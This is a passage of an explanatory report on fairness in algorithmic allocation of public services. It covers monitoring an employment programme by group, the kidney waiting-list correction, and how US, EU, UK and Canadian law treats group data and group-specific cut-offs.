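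In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a formula without race, and in 2022 the national transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates for its waiting list. The network gave hospitals a year from January 2023 to find the Black patients who would have qualified earlier and to backdate their waiting time. AP reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years and that more than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

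Some of the patients who received those 2,800 transplants would have received a kidney without the correction. The correction created no extra kidneys, so other patients moved down the list. It changed who comes first, as moving places from group B to group A does, but the case for it was stronger because the old order rested on a faulty measure. The correction also depended on old test results, and an agency that does not keep the scores it has given people could not work out whom it had passed over.

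### Monitoring the programme

An agency needs records of every step to find out which one has failed. For each person, the employment office should log:

- group membership, recorded before anyone is selected
- the score, the version of the model and the cut-off on that day
- the chance of getting a place, if there was a lottery
- what staff decided, and why if they overruled the score
- whether the person accepted, and the reason for any refusal
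- attendance, and whether the person had a job six months after registering

Each person's chance of getting a place is easy to forget, but evaluators need it to compare people fairly when some had better odds than others. Leaving out a step causes serious problems, as it did in Wisconsin, where records of the help schools gave were missing.

The office can then check different steps at different intervals.

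| When | What to check for each group | What to do if it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Number of people registering, share selected, share passed over by staff | Look for a cause, such as a closed factory or a new manager |
| Every three months | Take-up and reasons for refusing | Change the outreach |
| Every year | Recall and precision, measured against need without the course | Rebalance the lists or retrain the model |
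| Every year, adding each new year to the earlier ones | Effect of the offer, and the outcome gap | Repair the course, or stop it |
| After any change to the budget, the course or the rules | The forecast and the cut-offs | Calculate them again before the change takes effect |

Frequent checks produce false alarms, just as comparing many groups does. A monthly test of one measure has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. That is acceptable if an alarm only leads someone to look at the records. Before an alarm changes who gets a place, the office should ask for stronger evidence, such as the same result in the following quarter.

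The last row of the table matters because, once the course moves to the daytime, results from the evening course no longer show how well it works for group A, and the office has to start a new series. Scarcity prices like those in Los Angeles also go out of date when supply changes. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between their rule and the best possible result to changes in who registered and what housing was available after they had set the prices. A queue that keeps growing is a sign that the price for that type of housing is too low.

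Outcomes also arrive late. Someone who registers in January has no six-month result until July, and by then the office has filled many more places. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest using an early sign in the meantime, such as whether a client confirms that she will come to court. For jobseekers, this could be the number of interviews. The office would have to check that the sign means the same in each group, since an interview may lead to a job less often for people whom employers discriminate against.

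They also recommend learning during the launch by shifting places towards whatever seems to work. In their simulations, this helped more people than a fixed lottery did, and the best methods also led to better rules. But standard tests of whether a service works are easiest to apply when the odds stay fixed. An office that needs to compare the effect on two groups could keep a fixed lottery for some of its places.

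The office should decide before launch what would make it stop, as Amsterdam did when it settled what its pilot would measure. A rule that requires proof of failure may never take effect. For example, if the office held its lottery among 240 people in group A each year, its estimate of the effect of an offer would still have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way after five years, so even a useless course might appear to cut unemployment by several points.

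The office could instead set a deadline. For example, the course might continue for a group only if the estimated effect of an offer is at least four points after three years. A course with no effect would pass this test about 13% of the time. If an offer cut unemployment by 6.7 points, as it does in group A, the course would fail about 23% of the time. The office might lower the threshold if it has no better use for the money, or raise it if another course is ready to replace this one.

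## What the law requires and permits

An agency that wants to track gaps between groups has to record people's race, sex or disability. If it also wants to move programme places between groups, it has to treat people differently because of those characteristics. The table shows the law as of late 2026.

| | Must agencies measure effects by group? | May they hold group data to do so? | May they use a separate cut-off for each group? |
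|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal duty | Yes | By race, almost certainly not |
| European Union | No, but they must check the system for bias | Yes, on strict conditions | Only as limited positive action |
| United Kingdom | Not expressly, but they must make reasonable enquiries | Yes, but not to make decisions about individuals | Only if proportionate to a group's disadvantage |
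| Canada | They must monitor outcomes, though not expressly by group | Yes, if it relates directly to the programme | More easily, if the programme aims to help a disadvantaged group |

### United States: the end of the effects rules

US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as turning down jobseekers because they are Black. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification, such as running a course only in a suburb that few Black jobseekers can reach.

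Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many state and county services. The Supreme Court reads the statute as banning only intentional discrimination. But from 1966 the Justice Department's regulations also banned methods of running a programme that had a discriminatory effect, or had the effect of "defeating or substantially impairing accomplishment of the objectives of the program" for people of a particular race.

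That last clause came close to requiring programme fairness. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court applied another department's version of the clause to schools in San Francisco, where about 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry spoke no English and got no extra help. These pupils had the same teachers and textbooks as everyone else, but the Court found discrimination because they could not benefit from the lessons.

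In 2001 the Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue to enforce the effects rules, leaving enforcement to federal departments. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to end its use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that such liability forces organisations to rebalance outcomes along racial lines. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* replies that the order rests on a misunderstanding of the law, and objects that it pushes agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift settlements already won.

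The Department of Justice (2025) deleted the effects rules on 10 December 2025 without asking for public comments. It argued that the rules went beyond the statute and pressed organisations to consider race in order to avoid liability. It considered the view that looking at effects can expose subtle intentional discrimination, but decided that the drawbacks outweighed this benefit.

The practical loss is hard to judge. The department says its enforcement of the effects rules had been "minimal and sporadic" since 2001. It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews between the 2020 and 2024 financial years, and made about 21,600 awards over four years. It does not track how many of those investigations concerned only disparate impact. Even without investigations, the rules may have made some agencies more careful.

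Other departments followed in 2026. The Commerce Department published its rule in the Federal Register (2026) in April, and the Transportation Department's took effect in June. The Department of Labor (2026), which funds job training, changed its rules on 2 July. The health department (HHS), which also funds child protection, announced its change on 23 July, and the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule the same month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

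Some effects-based law remains in force because a department cannot repeal a statute. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. An Illinois law passed after *Sandoval* lets people sue state and local agencies over discriminatory effects. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional, but this opinion does not remove private or state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

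Agencies may also keep collecting data. The Justice Department kept a provision that recipients of its funding should be able to show how far members of minority groups benefit from their programmes. The provision concerns who gets the service, so a table of enrolments by race would probably satisfy it even if the service worked for only one group. Both the Justice Department and HHS will still accept statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

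A briefing by the law firm Pillsbury, *U.S. DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, notes that the rescission is in tension with July 2025 guidance, in which the Attorney General advised recipients to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. An agency that follows this advice needs race data, even though it no longer faces Title VI liability for the impact alone.

### What the federal AI rules kept

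The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. These rules do not bind the counties and states that run most of the programmes discussed so far.

The 2024 version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required that, before using AI that affected people's rights, agencies assess its impact on equity and fairness and mitigate any algorithmic discrimination, as Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* summarises. Agencies also had to test for significant differences in the system's performance between demographic groups, which tests the score and not the programme.

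The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, drops the separate equity duties. It still treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's access to housing, education, employment or important government services. For those uses, agencies must:

- test the system before launch, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
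- write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with existing processes
- describe any information in the data about legally protected classes, where applicable
- plan how to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination
- monitor the system for harmful effects, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies had until April 2026 to document compliance.

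The new memorandum therefore covers a programme's overall benefits but does not require agencies to break them down by group. An agency could report that a score had raised employment by two points without finding out that all of the gain went to men.

The minimum practices also do not apply to a score that is not a "principal basis" for decisions, which may be the case when caseworkers merely consult it, as in Flanders. Small, short pilots are exempt too, although agencies should still follow the practices where practicable. A pilot is often the best chance to measure effects, because the agency has not yet committed itself.

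### Separate cut-offs in the United States

The Los Angeles team gave each racial group its own cut-off. When a US government body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few classifications meet this standard. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A public agency that used the Los Angeles method today would face a serious risk of losing in court.

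Since 1991, Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, has explicitly banned different cut-offs by race or sex on tests used to select or refer people for jobs. The ban would not obviously apply to a housing list, but it could cover an employment office that ranks people for vacancies.

The most cited case in the dispute is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted immediately. Mostly white firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it can discard results for such a reason.

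The Court did not decide whether the city had also violated the Constitution. According to Spill's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a repost from a legal blog, Justice Scalia wrote that the Court was only postponing the conflict between disparate impact and equal protection.

On a broad reading of *Ricci*, an organisation may not change its selection because of the racial results. Joshua Kroll and colleagues took a version of this view in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) and concluded that designers should build fairness in beforehand instead of correcting the results. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that New Haven's mistake was to take away results from people who had already studied for and sat the exam, which an agency does not do when it audits its model and retrains it for next year's applicants.

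Kim's reading seems better for audits, since the Court did not forbid employers from checking a test for bias while designing it. But it gives less protection to separate cut-offs, because even if the agency sets them in advance, it still has to look up each applicant's race to know which one applies.

The Justice Department's 2025 rule also deleted a provision that let recipients use race, even without a finding of past discrimination, to overcome conditions limiting a group's participation. The department accepts that the Constitution allows a government to take narrowly tailored measures to remedy its own identified discrimination. The kidney network's backdating of Black patients' waiting time resembles such a remedy, because it reversed the effects of a formula that had treated patients differently by race.

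Agencies have options that carry less legal risk. Training the model to predict illness instead of medical cost would have brought many more Black patients into care management, without the model using anyone's race. Moving the invented office's course to the daytime would help parents in both groups. Courts may still ask whether a race-neutral change was a disguised racial preference. However, an appeals court upheld a Virginia school's decision to replace its entrance exam with places for the top pupils of each middle school, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

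Title VI does not cover sex, age or disability. Courts apply a less strict test to distinctions based on sex than to those based on race. Federal law sometimes requires agencies to adapt a service for disabled people.

### European Union: checking the system, not the programme

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to assign people to vocational training. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, but not if it profiles individuals. A jobseeker risk score like the Flemish one is therefore harder to exempt under the Act than under the US memorandum.

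The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027, so an agency launching a score now has a year before it must comply. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The developer of a high-risk system must examine the system's data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and try to prevent them. Article 10 of the original Act lets developers use sensitive data for this purpose, including data on ethnic origin or health, which EU data protection law otherwise tightly restricts. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not share it with other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus set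 out to extend this permission to more systems and to the organisations that use them.

The permission covers detecting and correcting bias in an AI system. An agency checking whether its course works equally well for Roma and non-Roma jobseekers is evaluating a service, so it will usually need another legal basis, such as the data protection rules for research and statistics. The deletion rule also makes data held under the permission unsuitable for a study that follows people for years.

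Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups might suffer, who will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. They then notify the supervisory authority. The assessment can consider harm from the whole decision process, so it covers more than an audit of the score. But it is a prediction, and public bodies do not have to check it against outcomes in each group.

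EU equality law still bans indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. The law also allows positive action to make up for a group's disadvantages, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited this in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women, and two years later it accepted one that left room to consider each candidate individually. Fixed cut-offs that differ by group look more like the rule the court rejected.

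### United Kingdom: a duty to find out

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty can apply to programme outcomes, because opportunity includes what happens after selection. Public bodies must consider equality properly, but the duty does not require them to achieve it.

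In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty to consider in its use of live facial recognition, because the force had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's refusal to share its training data as an excuse. An agency that buys a score from a company should expect courts to treat a similar refusal the same way.

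In a fairness analysis from February 2024, the Department for Work and Pensions found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in a model that flags possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The analysis became public after a freedom of information request. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision. It had not yet analysed disparities by race or sex.

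This audit of a punitive score covers who gets flagged and how often the flags are right. It does not show how long wrongly flagged people waited for money or how the delay affected them. The reassurance about staff is also weak without evidence of how they treat each group, as Amsterdam's pilot showed.

UK data protection law has the clearest rule on measuring effects. An organisation may process data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation to review whether groups have equality of opportunity or treatment. The rule does not allow it to use the data to make decisions about a particular person. An employment office could compare the results of its course by ethnicity, but it would need a separate justification to use the ethnicity data to decide who gets a place.

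Allocating by group can be lawful. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a Hackney housing charity's policy of letting its homes only to members of the Orthodox Jewish community. It held that the policy was a proportionate response to the particular difficulties they faced in finding housing. The law also allows bodies to treat disabled people more favourably than others.

### Canada: outcomes, but not by group

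Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, even when a system only assists an official. A department must complete a published questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, test the data for unintended bias, and assess how the system may affect people of different sexes, ethnicities, ages and other characteristics. After launch, the department must monitor outcomes and publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives.

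Of the four, this comes closest to a duty to measure programme outcomes. However, the duty to report on a programme's objectives does not specify a breakdown by group, and the group analysis concerns the design and modification of the system. A department could meet both requirements without estimating the programme's effect on each group.

Canadian constitutional law is more open to group allocation than US law. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects programmes that aim to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups. In *R. v. Kapp* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a fishing licence that gave three Indigenous communities exclusive access to a salmon fishery for 24 hours. The Court has also held that a neutral law can violate the right to equality through its effects, whatever its purpose.

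### Should agencies record group data?

An agency that does not know who belongs to which group cannot measure differential impact. It can infer race from names and addresses, but this tends to hide the differences the agency is looking for. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to show that the hospital score understated Black patients' illness only because the hospital had recorded race.

The main argument against recording this information is that it could be misused. The Dutch tax authority used applicants' nationality to select childcare benefit claims for scrutiny, and in 2021 the country's data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing. People who have been treated this way may reasonably refuse to answer, and if refusals differ between groups, the comparison between them becomes less reliable.

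The Justice Department also objects that racial categories are arbitrary, and that checking for unequal outcomes costs money and tempts organisations to balance the numbers by race. The categories are crude, but that is a reason to record more detail. The temptation is real where an agency can easily move places between groups, but it is smaller if the people who choose participants never see the data.

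France restricts this data the most. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may not classify people by ethnic origin or race, but may use facts such as nationality. A French agency could check whether a job programme works equally well for women and men, but would struggle to check whether it works equally well for Black and white French citizens.

Where the law allows it, an agency can reduce the risk by keeping group data for evaluation separate from casework. It asks for group membership before selection, explains why and lets people decline. An evaluation team stores the answers outside the case files, and neither caseworkers nor the scoring model can access them. A future government could still change these rules, so the agency should also set a deletion date that gives the study enough time to record people's outcomes.
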